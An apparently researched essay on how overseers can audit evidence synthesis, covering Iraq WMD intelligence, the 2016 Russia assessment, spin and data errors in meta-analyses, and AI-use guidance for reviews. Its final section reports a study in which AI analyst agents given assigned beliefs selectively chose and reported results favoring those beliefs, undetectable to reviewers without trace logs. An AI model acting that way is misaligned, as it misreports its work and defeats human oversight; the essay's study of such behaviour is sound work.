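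Several analysts said that the rush had damaged the wording. A CIA specialist in biological weapons would have preferred "we assess that Baghdad has," which better matched the body of the estimate, to a flat "has." Most of them also said that more time would not have changed their main conclusions, and the committee agreed that haste had caused none of the fundamental flaws. The drafters had copied much of the text from earlier papers, so many of the errors existed before the deadline was set. The missile section's judgment was reasonable despite the same deadline, which also suggests that haste did not cause the fundamental flaws.

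The agencies removed more expressions of doubt from the unclassified version, a White Paper, that they published that October. They deleted the words "we judge" from two statements about biological weapons. They also removed an admission that they had "little specific information" about the chemical stockpile, and left out the Air Force's dissent on the drones. They added the phrase "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" to one sentence about biological weapons, although the corresponding judgment in the classified estimate did not contain it.

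An audit that stopped at the synthesizer's own text would have missed all of this. But comparing the two versions line by line takes little more skill than checking the inputs, and anyone cleared to read both could have done it before publication.

### Curveball, a failure of gathering

The judgments about Iraq's biological weapons had a different origin. President Bush set up the WMD Commission in February 2004 to examine US intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, chaired it. Much of its 2005 report concerns an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball, who falsely claimed that Iraq made biological agents in mobile laboratories, a story he had invented. *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the commission called the reliance on him, and the failure to scrutinize his claims,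 the "primary reason" for the misjudgment of Iraq's biological programs.

Curveball spoke to German intelligence, which gave the Americans almost no access to him. According to Jervis, the Germans told them, wrongly, that he spoke no English and disliked Americans. One American met him once and came away doubtful. US defense intelligence officers translated and passed along the reports, and analysts in Washington read summaries of German summaries. Even if everyone in this chain had copied the previous document faithfully, the story would still have been false. The overseer needed to check the informant himself, including what he could have seen and whether anyone else had seen it.

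The analysts who synthesized the evidence then made the problem worse. When satellite photographs seemed to contradict one of Curveball's main claims, they dismissed the photographs as the product of Iraqi deception. Some of the CIA officers who handled incoming reports thought the analysts should validate a source by checking whether his reports fit other evidence. The analysts trusted Curveball because his reports fit their expectations, and then treated those reports as further evidence that they were right. Jervis adds that the reports may have fit so well because Curveball had looked up the subject on the internet.

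Analysts also overestimated how many separate sources they had, because the description of a source could change from one report to the next. This led to double counting, as in the earlier example of the three officers who shared one informant. What Curveball had said about biological weapons also led analysts to raise their chemical weapons estimates and state them more firmly.

CIA operations officers did not start vetting Curveball until late 2002. His claims still went into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003, as the National Security Archive recounts. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) drew attention to a passage at the end of the commission's Iraq section about two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability.

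### Would better analysis have changed the answer?

Jervis, a political scientist who had also done a government study of the case, accepts that the analysts made serious and correctable errors but argues that correcting them would have made the estimate less certain without reversing it. Iraq had built such weapons before, had used chemical weapons against Iran and was obstructing inspectors. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed in the programs. Even the State Department's bureau, the most skeptical US agency on the nuclear question, said only that the evidence was insufficient. Jervis thinks the evidence would have met the standard of proof for a civil suit against Saddam Hussein but not for a criminal trial.

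The truth was also very hard to believe. Saddam had given up his active programs but wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think that he still had the weapons. Jervis found nobody, even among the war's opponents, who had proposed anything close to this before the war.

Jervis also objects to the Senate committee's standard. When the committee found a judgment "not supported by the intelligence," it often meant that analysts had inferred it from indirect signs. He replies that most of an analyst's work is making such inferences, because clear and reliable direct reports are rare. He suspects the committee assumed that wrong conclusions must have been badly reasoned, and doubts that it would have written the same report if the weapons had been found.

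The two positions are closer than this suggests on chemical and biological weapons, since the committee also called the underlying suspicion reasonable and criticized the certainty with which it was stated. They differ more on the nuclear program, because the committee found the judgment on it unsupported, while Jervis thinks sound analysis would still have concluded that Iraq seemed to be pursuing all kinds of banned weapons.

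Much of this disagreement turns on how to count years of searching that produced no clear evidence. Suppose an analyst starts out 80% sure that Iraq has active programs, and thinks that the search would miss an active program 40% of the time. After the search fails, the probability should be

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.62

This is Jervis's outcome, a weaker version of the same conclusion. If the search would miss an active program only 10% of the time, the probability that one exists falls to 29% and the conclusion reverses. If Iraq hides its programs well enough that the search would miss them 90% of the time, the probability is still 78%, so finding nothing hardly changes the estimate.

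The analysts reasoned as if the last case were true. According to Jervis, they took Iraqi concealment for granted and never asked what evidence would show that there was nothing to hide. They then treated finding nothing as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding its weapons. Jervis's claim that the conclusion would have survived therefore depends on a quantity that nobody estimated at the time. An overseer who could question only one assumption in the estimate should have questioned the one about concealment.

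Jervis doubts that less certain intelligence estimates would have stopped President Bush, but he also doubts that Powell and many Democrats in Congress would have supported the war if they had been better informed.

### Reviewing a judgment that nobody can verify

In December 2016 the CIA, FBI and National Security Agency (NSA) prepared an assessment of Russian interference in that year's US presidential election, and a public version followed in January 2017. The agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and to damage Hillary Clinton. They also judged that Putin had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this judgment, and the NSA had moderate confidence.

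In April 2020 the Senate intelligence committee, then under a Republican chairman, published a bipartisan review of the assessment. The committee found it well reasoned and saw no reason to dispute its conclusions. The people who had prepared it told the committee they had faced no political pressure. The committee also considered the split over confidence a legitimate difference that had been properly explained.

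The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) was more critical. The review called the overall assessment "defensible" and praised its sourcing, which included 173 intelligence reports and 74 citations of public material. It did not reject the "aspired" judgment, but said the judgment deserved only the moderate confidence that the NSA had given it.

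The assessment defined high confidence as generally requiring good information from multiple sources, but the "aspired" judgment relied mainly on one secret report. The first draft combined that judgment with the other two goals in a single finding. Several strong sources supported those two goals, so the combined finding seemed to merit high confidence. When the NSA and others objected, the authors separated the third goal, which revealed how weak its support was. An overseer who doesn't know what Putin wanted can still split a compound conclusion into parts and ask which evidence supports each one.

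The secret report passed an unusually strict input check. The CIA reviewers went back to the raw intelligence and confirmed that the report reproduced a crucial clause accurately. They also found that its interpretation fit the raw intelligence best. Even so, a senior operations officer said of the clause that "five people read it five ways."

The reviewers found a more serious fault in the authors' omissions. The authors cited the part of one credible source that supported the first two goals, but omitted information from the same source that conflicted with the third. They also left out a small number of other credible reports suggesting that Putin cared less about who won. They did not explore any alternative explanation, although the NSA had given the possibility of one as a reason for its lower confidence.

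Time was even shorter than in 2002. The main authors had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to coordinate it with other agencies. The reviewers believed that this pressure had probably led readers to focus on wording and sourcing rather than on larger changes to the argument. They made this judgment eight years later, but it fits the idea that hurried overseers fall back on the checks that are easiest to complete.

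The 2020 and 2025 reviews differ most over a dossier of unverified claims about Trump compiled by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. The Senate committee found that the dossier had not been used to support the assessment's judgments. The CIA reviewers noted that agency heads had put a summary of it in an annex, over the authors' objections, with a statement that the analysts had not relied on it. But the main text referred to the annex in a list of points supporting the "aspired" judgment. Analysts may reach a conclusion without a piece of evidence and still leave readers thinking that it counted, so an audit should check both which evidence the analysts relied on and which evidence the text presents as support.

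The two accounts are partly compatible on political pressure. The drafters also told the CIA that nobody had pushed them toward a conclusion. But the reviewers objected that CIA Director John Brennan had told the whole workforce about a "strong consensus" among agency heads shortly before the only coordination meeting. They thought this could have discouraged debate.

The reviewers' independence is disputed as well. Director John Ratcliffe, who ordered the 2025 review, had vocally supported Trump in Congress, according to Stars and Stripes (2025), and had long challenged how the agencies handled the Russia investigation. In *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, DiResta (2025) accused Ratcliffe of encouraging a rewriting of history. The CIA (2025) described the reviewers as career professionals with decades of experience, and their review is more favorable to the assessment than much of the surrounding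 argument.

After the invasion of Iraq, searchers could look for the weapons, but nobody can look up what Putin privately hoped for in 2016. Reviewers of the judgment about his hopes could still establish how many sources supported it, which contrary reports its authors had omitted, and who had been unable to read the evidence. These facts didn't settle how much confidence the judgment deserved. The Senate committee accepted the agencies' disagreement about that, while the CIA reviewers sided with the NSA.

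### What inquiries cannot establish

Investigators usually know how events turned out. The Senate staff sensibly tried to ignore postwar discoveries, but people cannot simply forget what they know, and the committee had opened its inquiry because something seemed to have gone wrong.

Studying only failures also makes it hard to identify causes. Suppose half of all estimates skip outside review, and outside review makes no difference to their accuracy. An inquiry into ten failures would still find about five that had skipped it, and the omission would look like an explanation for each of them. Jervis makes this criticism of his own book, which covers two failures and no successes.

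Comparisons within a single case help somewhat, and Jervis uses one to test whether political pressure explains the Iraq errors. The Bush administration also wanted evidence of a working relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but the agencies refused to conclude that one existed, despite repeated challenges. He concludes that pressure did not produce the weapons judgments, though it probably encouraged certainty and discouraged a second look when inspectors found nothing in early 2003. The Senate committee found no evidence that pressure had caused the exaggerations.

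The WMD Commission studied Libya and al-Qaeda in Afghanistan as well as Iraq, but these are still far too few cases to show how often synthesis fails compared with gathering. Investigators also may not see all the evidence. The White House refused to give the Senate committee the president's daily intelligence briefs, so the committee could not fully determine what policymakers had been told.

Inquiries are also too slow and expensive for ordinary use. The committee's staff spent a year on prewar intelligence about one country. The agencies have since adopted written analytic standards that graders can apply to routine reports, provided different graders reach similar verdicts.

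## Studies of published systematic reviews

Systematic reviews offer far more material than official inquiries, since thousands have been published and each gives its method, results and conclusion in one document. An outsider can compare the reviewers' findings with their conclusions and check the underlying data.

### Which steps two people do

Most reviews of medical treatments follow the same eight steps.

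| Step | What reviewers do | Do two people usually do it separately? | Can an outsider redo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Fix the question, outcomes and inclusion rules in advance | No | An outsider can compare a published protocol with the finished review |
| Search | Run queries in databases | No | Yes, if the review prints the queries |
| Screening | Decide which studies qualify | Yes, though rapid reviews often use one person | Yes, with a list of the excluded studies |
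| Data extraction | Copy the numbers from each study | Yes | Yes, from the original studies |
| Risk-of-bias rating | Judge whether flaws in a study could have distorted its result | Yes | Yes, but the ratings may differ |
| Pooling | Combine the studies' results into one estimate | No | Yes, exactly |
| Certainty rating | Rate how far to trust each estimate | Sometimes | Yes, but the ratings may differ |
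| Conclusion | State what the evidence means | Rarely | Only by weighing the evidence again |

A second person helps with screening because reviewers overlook studies. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that one person screening abstracts has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. If two people missed studies independently and the team kept every study that either of them selected, the risk would fall to 0.13 × 0.13, or about 2%. The gain is probably smaller, because both people are likely to miss studies with badly written abstracts.

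Pooling is arithmetic, so a second person adds little. In the simplest method, each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of imprecision. Suppose one trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 4 points, with a standard error of 1, and another finds a drop of 10 points, with a standard error of 2. The weights are 1 and 1/4, and the pooled effect is

(1 × 4 + 1/4 × 10) / (1 + 1/4) = 5.2

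Anyone who has those four numbers will calculate 5.2. Whether doctors should prescribe the drug is a different kind of question. Review teams usually write one answer to it together, and they rarely give a colleague the results and ask for a separate conclusion.

### Favorable conclusions from unfavorable results

Yank, Rennie and Bero (2007), in *Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses*, examined whether drug-company money is associated with more favorable results, more favorable conclusions, or both. After removing duplicates and close overlaps, they had 124 meta-analyses (reviews that pool the results of at least two studies) of blood-pressure drugs in adults, published through 2004.

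Of these, 49 had financial ties to a single drug company. The researchers counted a tie if the paper or its journal supplement disclosed one, or if the first author had disclosed one in an article on these drugs in the previous three years. The other 75 included 14 with ties to several companies, 27 with ties to nonprofit bodies such as universities and governments, and 9 with ties to both kinds of funder. The remaining 25 gave no funding statement.

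The researchers coded the result and the conclusion of each paper separately. A result was favorable only if it showed a statistically significant advantage for the drug under study. A conclusion was favorable if it supported the drug. Neutral, negative and unclear findings counted as not favorable.

Of the 49 meta-analyses tied to one company, 27 (55%) had favorable results and 45 (92%) had favorable conclusions, so at least 18 reached a favorable conclusion without a favorable result. The gap was smaller for meta-analyses tied to two or more companies, of which 57% had favorable results and 79% had favorable conclusions, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2007). Results and conclusions matched closely in meta-analyses funded entirely by nonprofits.

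Ties to one company did not predict favorable results. They did predict favorable conclusions, with odds 4.09 times as high as in the other 75 papers (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 12.83). After adjustment for the quality of each paper's methods, the ratio was 5.11. The unadjusted ratio implies that 55 of the other 75 papers, or 73%, also had favorable conclusions:

(45/4) / (55/20) ≈ 4.09

An input check would not have caught the mismatches, because they don't depend on any trial being misquoted, but someone reading the results and the conclusion side by side could have. Yank and colleagues called the mismatches a failure of peer review, since editors and reviewers must have read both sections before publication.

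The weak point of the study is the coding. One researcher, who knew who had funded each paper, coded all 124. A second, who did not know, coded a random 24. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.74 for results but only 0.60 for conclusions. About 80% of the conclusions were favorable, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 68% of the time. A kappa of 0.60 then means that they actually agreed on about

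0.68 + 0.60 × 0.32 ≈ 0.87

of the conclusions, which leaves roughly three disagreements in 24.

A critic whose company writes manuscripts for drug firms looked up a few of the papers. In *How valid were the assessments of concordance between results and conclusions?* (BMJ, 2011), the critic objected that the study had coded one paper as favoring losartan, although that paper described losartan and three rival drugs as comparable.

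A few such errors would weaken the comparison between funders. If two of the 45 favorable conclusions in the one-company group were really neutral, and the other group contained no mistakes, the unadjusted odds ratio would drop to 2.6, with a confidence interval of about 0.96 to 7.1, which includes the value for no association, 1. The mismatch within the one-company group would be less affected, because 43 favorable conclusions would still far exceed 27 favorable results. *Influence of pharmaceutical funding on the conclusions of meta-analyses*, an editorial published with the study, judged the main findings likely to be robust despite the subjective coding.

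A mismatch does not prove that a conclusion is wrong. A review that finds no difference in blood pressure can reasonably favor a drug with fewer side effects, but it should give that reason, and an overseer can look for it.

### Two reviews of the same drugs

Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche (2006), in *Cochrane reviews compared with industry supported meta-analyses and other meta-analyses*, paired each Cochrane review with a journal meta-analysis that compared the same drugs for the same disease and was published within two years of it. They found 24 pairs. Drug companies had supported eight of the journal meta-analyses, seven had nonprofit support or none, and support for the other nine was undeclared.

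Seven of the eight company-supported papers reached a conclusion about the drug, and all seven recommended the newer drug without reservations. None of the matching Cochrane reviews did, although the estimated effects were similar on average. Six of the eight Cochrane reviews questioned whether the trials or their results were sound or relevant. Seven cited the newer drug's higher cost as a problem, which no company-supported paper did.

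In one pair, the difference clearly arose after the evidence-gathering, because both reviews pooled the same two trials of enoxaparin, a blood thinner, with the same 7,081 patients. The Cochrane review called for new trials with longer follow-up and noted that the older drug was cheaper. The company-supported review cited an economic study that had found enoxaparin lowered the total cost of care.

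The other pairs are harder to interpret because the estimated effects varied between reviews by more than chance would explain, partly because the reviewers had included different trials. In a comparison of antidepressants, the company-supported paper lacked 12 trials that met its own criteria and included 20 unpublished ones from the company's files. An overseer who examined only the wording of the paper's conclusion would have missed this problem in the evidence.

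In three of the seven pairs without declared company support, the two reviews also favored different drugs, so money was not the only source of disagreement. One of these pairs concerned stroke prevention in people with an irregular heartbeat. Both teams included the same trials, but one strongly favored warfarin and the other antiplatelet drugs, because they weighed benefits against harms differently. Rechecking the evidence cannot settle such a dispute. An overseer can ask the synthesizer to state the estimated benefits and harms separately from the view of which matters more.

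Jørgensen and colleagues knew which review was which, worked at or with a Cochrane center, and acknowledged that their sample was small. A follow-up, *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* (2008), found a weaker pattern. Four of ten company-supported papers recommended the newer drug without reservations, compared with four of 18 others. Chance could easily produce that difference. However, in all four company-supported papers that did so, the company sold the recommended drug but not the comparison drug.

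### Money, profession or prior belief

The funding studies are observational, so they cannot show that money changed the conclusions. Companies may pay for reviews of drugs that already look good, but that would probably have produced more favorable results as well, and Yank and colleagues found no association between funding and favorable results. Authors who already believe in a drug may also be more willing to take its maker's money, in which case they would have drawn generous conclusions without it.

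*Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* reports that six of eight conclusions by authors with a declared financial interest were favorable, compared with ten of 32 by authors who declared none. Favorable conclusions were also more common among clinicians (12 of 19) than among authors from public health and epidemiology (13 of 40). The smallest group has only eight conclusions, too few to separate the effect of financial interest from that of profession.

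The matched pairs have a similar problem. A Cochrane review and a company-supported paper differ in method and format as well as in funding, and Cochrane's rules for authors encourage caution.

Disclosure is also patchy. *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in meta-analyses of drug trials* found no stated funding source in 13 of 29 papers. *Conflicts of interest and industry funding declared in systematic reviews* found that in 2019, half of Cochrane reviews had an author who declared a financial conflict, compared with 16% of reviews in other journals. Cochrane authors may disclose more, and disclosure rules can make careful journals look worse in this way.

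Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) reviewed this literature in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews* and were uncertain whether such conflicts are associated with different results. They still advised readers of reviews with these conflicts to treat the conclusions with skepticism and appraise the methods. The cause of a mismatch between results and conclusions matters little to an overseer deciding what to reread, but it matters more for prevention, because a ban on company funding would do nothing about authors who favor a treatment for other reasons.

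### How common is spin?

Researchers use the term *spin* for reporting that makes findings look better than they are. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) found spin across many kinds of medical research, but also that studies defined and measured it differently.

Most studies that count spin in systematic reviews check the abstract, which many readers rely on, against a list of spin types. *Spin in Abstracts of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses of Melanoma Therapies* covers 200 reviews, and *Assessment of "Spin" in the abstracts of systematic reviews* covers 54 on shoulder, arm and hand surgery. *Spin and reporting bias in the use of platelet-rich plasma* (2025) covers 79 reviews of injecting patients' own blood platelets to treat knee arthritis.

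| Subject | Reviews | Any spin | Claimed a benefit despite a high risk of bias in the studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma treatments | 200 | 38% | 8% |
| Upper-limb surgery | 54 | 52% | 41% |
| Platelet injections for knee arthritis | 79 | 100% | 85% |

In *Three in every four systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, Gottardi, Chalmers and colleagues (2025) report a figure between the last two for a type of knee-ligament surgery.

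The "any spin" column mixes serious and minor faults. The platelet researchers also counted failures to report wide confidence intervals or the number of patients in the main analysis, which makes it much harder for a review to be rated free of spin. The last column is more useful because it covers only overconfident conclusions. Its range is still wide, which may be partly because some teams rated the underlying studies more strictly than others.

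The clearest mismatch, a treatment recommendation that the findings do not support, appeared in 2% of the melanoma abstracts and 37% of the platelet abstracts. Overstated conclusions seem to be rare in some fields and common in others, so an overseer cannot assume that an error rate from one field applies to another.

### Extraction errors

Data extraction errors are common, even though extraction is among the easiest steps to check. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) summarizes the main studies. In a 2007 JAMA paper, Gøtzsche and colleagues took 27 meta-analyses, picked two trials at random from each and had two people extract the data again. In 63% of the meta-analyses, at least one of the two trials contained an error. They then recalculated the pooled result for some of the meta-analyses, and the published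 result was wrong in 70% of those.

A common mistake is to confuse the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ, with the standard error, which measures how precisely a study estimates their average. Many meta-analyses express an effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so in a group of 49 it is seven times smaller. Dividing by it instead turns a moderate effect of 0.5 into a very large one of 3.5.

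*With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* reports this error in some of the most cited meta-analyses on strength training. Five of the 20 papers contained a total of 22 effects larger than 3.0, and 13 of those came from using the wrong measure. Effects this large are easy to spot on the standard chart of each study's effect, yet these had survived peer review and years of citation.

Outsiders can find such errors without the original team's help. *Intermittent Catheterization* describes a 2014 Cochrane review in which the data for six of the eight trials in one analysis did not match the original publications. Some numbers were correct but were listed under the wrong heading.

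It is less clear how often these mistakes change a conclusion. Jones and others checked 42 Cochrane reviews and found errors in half of them, according to Mathes and colleagues. Every data-handling error changed a summary result, but none changed a conclusion. Carroll and colleagues compared three reviews of the same hip-replacement trials. They found extraction errors in 8% to 42% of the data, depending on the outcome and the review, but the pooled risk ratios differed by only 0.01 to 0.05. They used their own review as the standard, so some of the "errors" may have been defensible choices about which figure to use. However, the strength-training researchers had to replace one paper in their sample because its journal had retracted it for statistical errors that led to a wrong conclusion.

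A conclusion that stays the same when the numbers change may be robust, or it may never have depended much on the numbers, as the blood-pressure study suggests about some papers. To tell which, an overseer can ask the authors beforehand which result would change their conclusion.

These studies do not show whether extraction or synthesis fails more often, because their percentages measure different things. Gøtzsche and colleagues counted any error in a sampled trial, while Yank and colleagues compared one judgment with another. In *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* (2013), Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that extraction by two people reduces errors, while a reviewer's experience makes no apparent difference.

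### GRADE and the certainty of evidence

Before drawing a conclusion from the pooled estimate, many reviewers rate how far readers should trust it, usually with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *A comprehensive guide to conduct a systematic review and meta-analysis* (2025) explains that raters grade each outcome separately. In a review of a blood-pressure drug, they might rate the evidence on blood pressure as high certainty and the evidence on strokes as low certainty because few patients had a stroke.

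GRADE has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies normally starts at low. Raters lower the level for any of five reasons:

- The studies have a high risk of bias.
- Their results are inconsistent.
- They concern different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
- The estimate is imprecise.
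- Unfavorable studies have probably gone unpublished.

Each reason can lower the rating by one level, or two if the problem is severe. Raters can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large. Suppose that several randomized trials find a drug reduces strokes, but half of them were poorly blinded and the pooled estimate has a wide confidence interval. A rater who lowers the rating once for each problem would move it from high to low. A second rater who thinks the poor blinding did not matter would lower it only to moderate.

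GRADE guidance says to write that a treatment "probably" has an effect when certainty is moderate and "may" have one when it is low, so an overseer can fairly easily check whether a conclusion is overstated. For example, an overseer who sees "reduces strokes" beside a low rating can identify the overstatement without assessing the trials. This check depends on the rating being right. If reviewers missed the contrary studies, they may rate one-sided evidence as consistent and precise.

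### What the appraisal tools ask about the conclusion

Editors and guideline writers use standard checklists to judge whole reviews. The two best known today are AMSTAR 2 (2017) and ROBIS (2016). Both the blood-pressure study and the study of matched pairs used an older index by Oxman and Guyatt.

| Tool | Earlier steps it covers | What it asks about the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Oxman and Guyatt's index | Search, selection, appraisal and pooling | Whether the data support the stated conclusion |
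| AMSTAR 2 | Protocol, search, selection, extraction, appraisal and pooling | Whether the authors considered bias in the studies, and differences between their results, when discussing the findings |
| ROBIS | Inclusion rules, search and selection, data collection and appraisal, synthesis | Whether the interpretation deals with faults in the earlier steps, considers how relevant the studies are, and avoids stressing results merely because they are significant |

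The oldest tool includes the most direct question, whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but gives it little weight. Yank and colleagues used a version with nine questions worth two points each, so a meta-analysis with a wholly unsupported conclusion could still score 16 out of 18. In their sample, higher scores were associated with favorable results but not with conclusions.

AMSTAR 2 has 16 items, seven of them critical, and only one critical item, number 13, is mainly about interpretation. A team could find no difference between two drugs, discuss the trials' weaknesses at length, recommend the newer drug and still pass that item. ROBIS comes closer to auditing the conclusion because its questions about interpretation feed into the overall verdict. But neither tool requires the appraiser to draw a separate conclusion from the evidence, and ROBIS depends heavily on the appraiser's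 judgment.

*An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* applied AMSTAR 2 to 220 meta-analyses, and 209 (95%) failed even the limited test in item 13. Because so many reviews fail this item, an editor learns little from it about any one review. The figure does suggest that authors in this field commonly write their conclusions without returning to the quality of their evidence.

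### What AI guidance leaves to people

Since 2025, evidence-synthesis organizations have issued rules for reviewers who use AI. Much of this guidance comes from RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of three papers by more than 30 contributors. In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy), the health organization JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence endorsed its aims in a position statement by Flemyng and colleagues.

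The statement makes authors responsible for the whole review and requires human oversight of any AI they use. Authors must disclose AI use whenever the system makes or suggests a judgment. This covers screening, extraction, risk-of-bias and GRADE ratings, synthesis across studies, and text about the strength or implications of the evidence. Authors must also show that the tool will not undermine the review's conclusions.

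In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* (2026), Thomas and Hair described two ways to check an AI tool. Reviewers can *validate* a tool for screening, extraction or quality assessment by testing how well it performs in their particular review. When they use a tool to draft text, frame questions or translate search queries, they must *verify* the outputs themselves. Thomas and Hair acknowledged that the field has no agreed threshold for good enough performance. In a related presentation, *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz advised reviewers to consider rejecting a tool if they cannot monitor or audit its outputs.

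The rules are stricter for the later steps of a review. Nested Knowledge, a software company that sells AI tools for reviewers, summarized the April 2026 version of *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*. According to the company, reviewers may rely on a validated tool for screening but should not use language models to pool results across studies or interpret them, though statistical software can do the pooling. The company describes AI as a supplement to human judgment in rating the quality of studies and the certainty of evidence. It adds that good training data for these ratings are hard to assemble because human raters agree so poorly with one another.

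Cochrane's group for rapid reviews, which shorten some steps to save time, is stricter. Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, tell authors not to automate any step fully. A person must verify all AI outputs, make the final decisions and take responsibility for interpreting the evidence. The group cites tests in which AI tools got between 4% and 31% of extractions wrong, with a median of 14%. It also cites research in which people made errors in up to half of the data elements they extracted, so it encourages using AI as a second extractor when a team has only one person to extract data.

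This guidance specifies who should draw the conclusion but gives much less detail about how anyone else should check it. Gartlehner and colleagues expect more automated reviews that read well but lack critical evaluation, and they look to peer reviewers and editors to catch them. But the 45 favorable conclusions about blood-pressure drugs all had human authors who were responsible for their work, and peer reviewers and editors had read those papers too.

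## Experiments in which many analysts conclude from the same evidence

The paired drug reviews were hard to compare when they included different trials. Experimenters can avoid this by giving every analyst the same evidence. Any difference between the analysts' conclusions must then arise after the evidence is gathered.

### Twenty-nine answers from one soccer dataset

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. All the teams had the same records, which covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees those players had played under during their careers. Each team chose its own statistical method and *covariates*, the other factors an analysis adjusts for, such as a player's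 position.

Twenty teams found that dark-skinned players received significantly more red cards, and nine found no significant relationship. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference.

The teams disagreed less than these figures suggest. Of the 29 estimates, 27 were above 1, and the highest was almost uninformative, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. The cutoff for statistical significance also exaggerated the split. Two teams estimated 1.28, one with an interval of 1.04 to 1.57 and the other with 0.77 to 2.13, so only the first counted as finding a relationship.

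Silberzahn and colleagues checked several possible signs of a weaker analysis, and none explained the spread in results, so an overseer could not have settled the matter by using them to discard analyses. Teams with more statistical expertise varied about as much as the others, and the team leaders' initial beliefs did not predict their results. Analysts also rated one another's methods before seeing any results. The median estimate was 1.31 for the higher-rated methods and 1.28 for the rest.

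Comparing the results was more productive, because it led one team leader to notice that adjusting for league and club might explain some of the nonsignificant findings. The dataset listed each player's league and club at the time of collection, but counted red cards from his whole career. The organizers then asked the ten teams that had adjusted for league or club to rerun their models without those covariates.

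After the teams discussed all the results, their leaders' beliefs about the question varied much less than when they submitted their final analyses. In the last survey, 78% of the analysts agreed that the relationship was positive and that its cause was unknown. Discussion can also produce agreement through social pressure, so an overseer who wants independent conclusions should collect them before the discussion.

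### Seventy-three teams and a broader question

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment, in which 161 researchers in 73 teams used the same survey data from many countries to test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policies. Their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The organizers coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a similar case in brain imaging, in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one dataset and no two teams prepared the images in the same way.

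Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the immigration teams were testing several hypotheses. The data included at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, covering areas such as pensions, healthcare and housing. Immigration could reduce support for one policy and raise it for another, so two teams could report opposite results and both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points are fair, and an overseer can address Engzell's objection by requiring the plan to specify the exact quantity to estimate.

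*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalyzed the same experiment and proposed that researchers' views on immigration explain some of the spread. Before seeing the data, the researchers had said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Teams in favor of immigration reported more positive effects, and teams against it reported more negative ones. Five research design choices accounted for about two thirds of the gap. Borjas and Breznau argued that the 2022 analysis missed this pattern because it compared teams with different views while holding their design choices constant, which hides any effect the views have through those choices.

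The finding is disputed. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, a comment on the paper, reproduced its numbers but concluded that the association depends on a coding error. The raw gap was also small, and became large only after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' characteristics, above all their academic disciplines.

### AI analysts with assigned beliefs

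Experimenters can't randomly assign political views to human researchers, but they can do something similar with AI agents. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a dataset, a question and one of two opposing beliefs. The study used four questions, including the one about immigration. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one of them. The instructions told every agent to analyze the data rigorously and did not ask for a particular result.

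Agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results on all four questions. Their estimates were nearly identical in the first round. The gap grew as the agents decided what to try next, and grew again when each chose which model to report. On immigration, the gap was 72% as large as the one between human teams with opposing views, though that comparison relies on the disputed human data. In a test that didn't rely on it, the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes. The agents' results still differed in the direction of their assigned beliefs, by about 40% as much as before.

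A second AI model found no major error in 137 of the 160 final reports. Human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training examined 40 of the reports, three reviewers to each, and a majority passed 31. These reviewers saw only one of each agent's 100 analyses, so they could not tell whether the agent had chosen it for its result. An overseer would need the trace log to find out.

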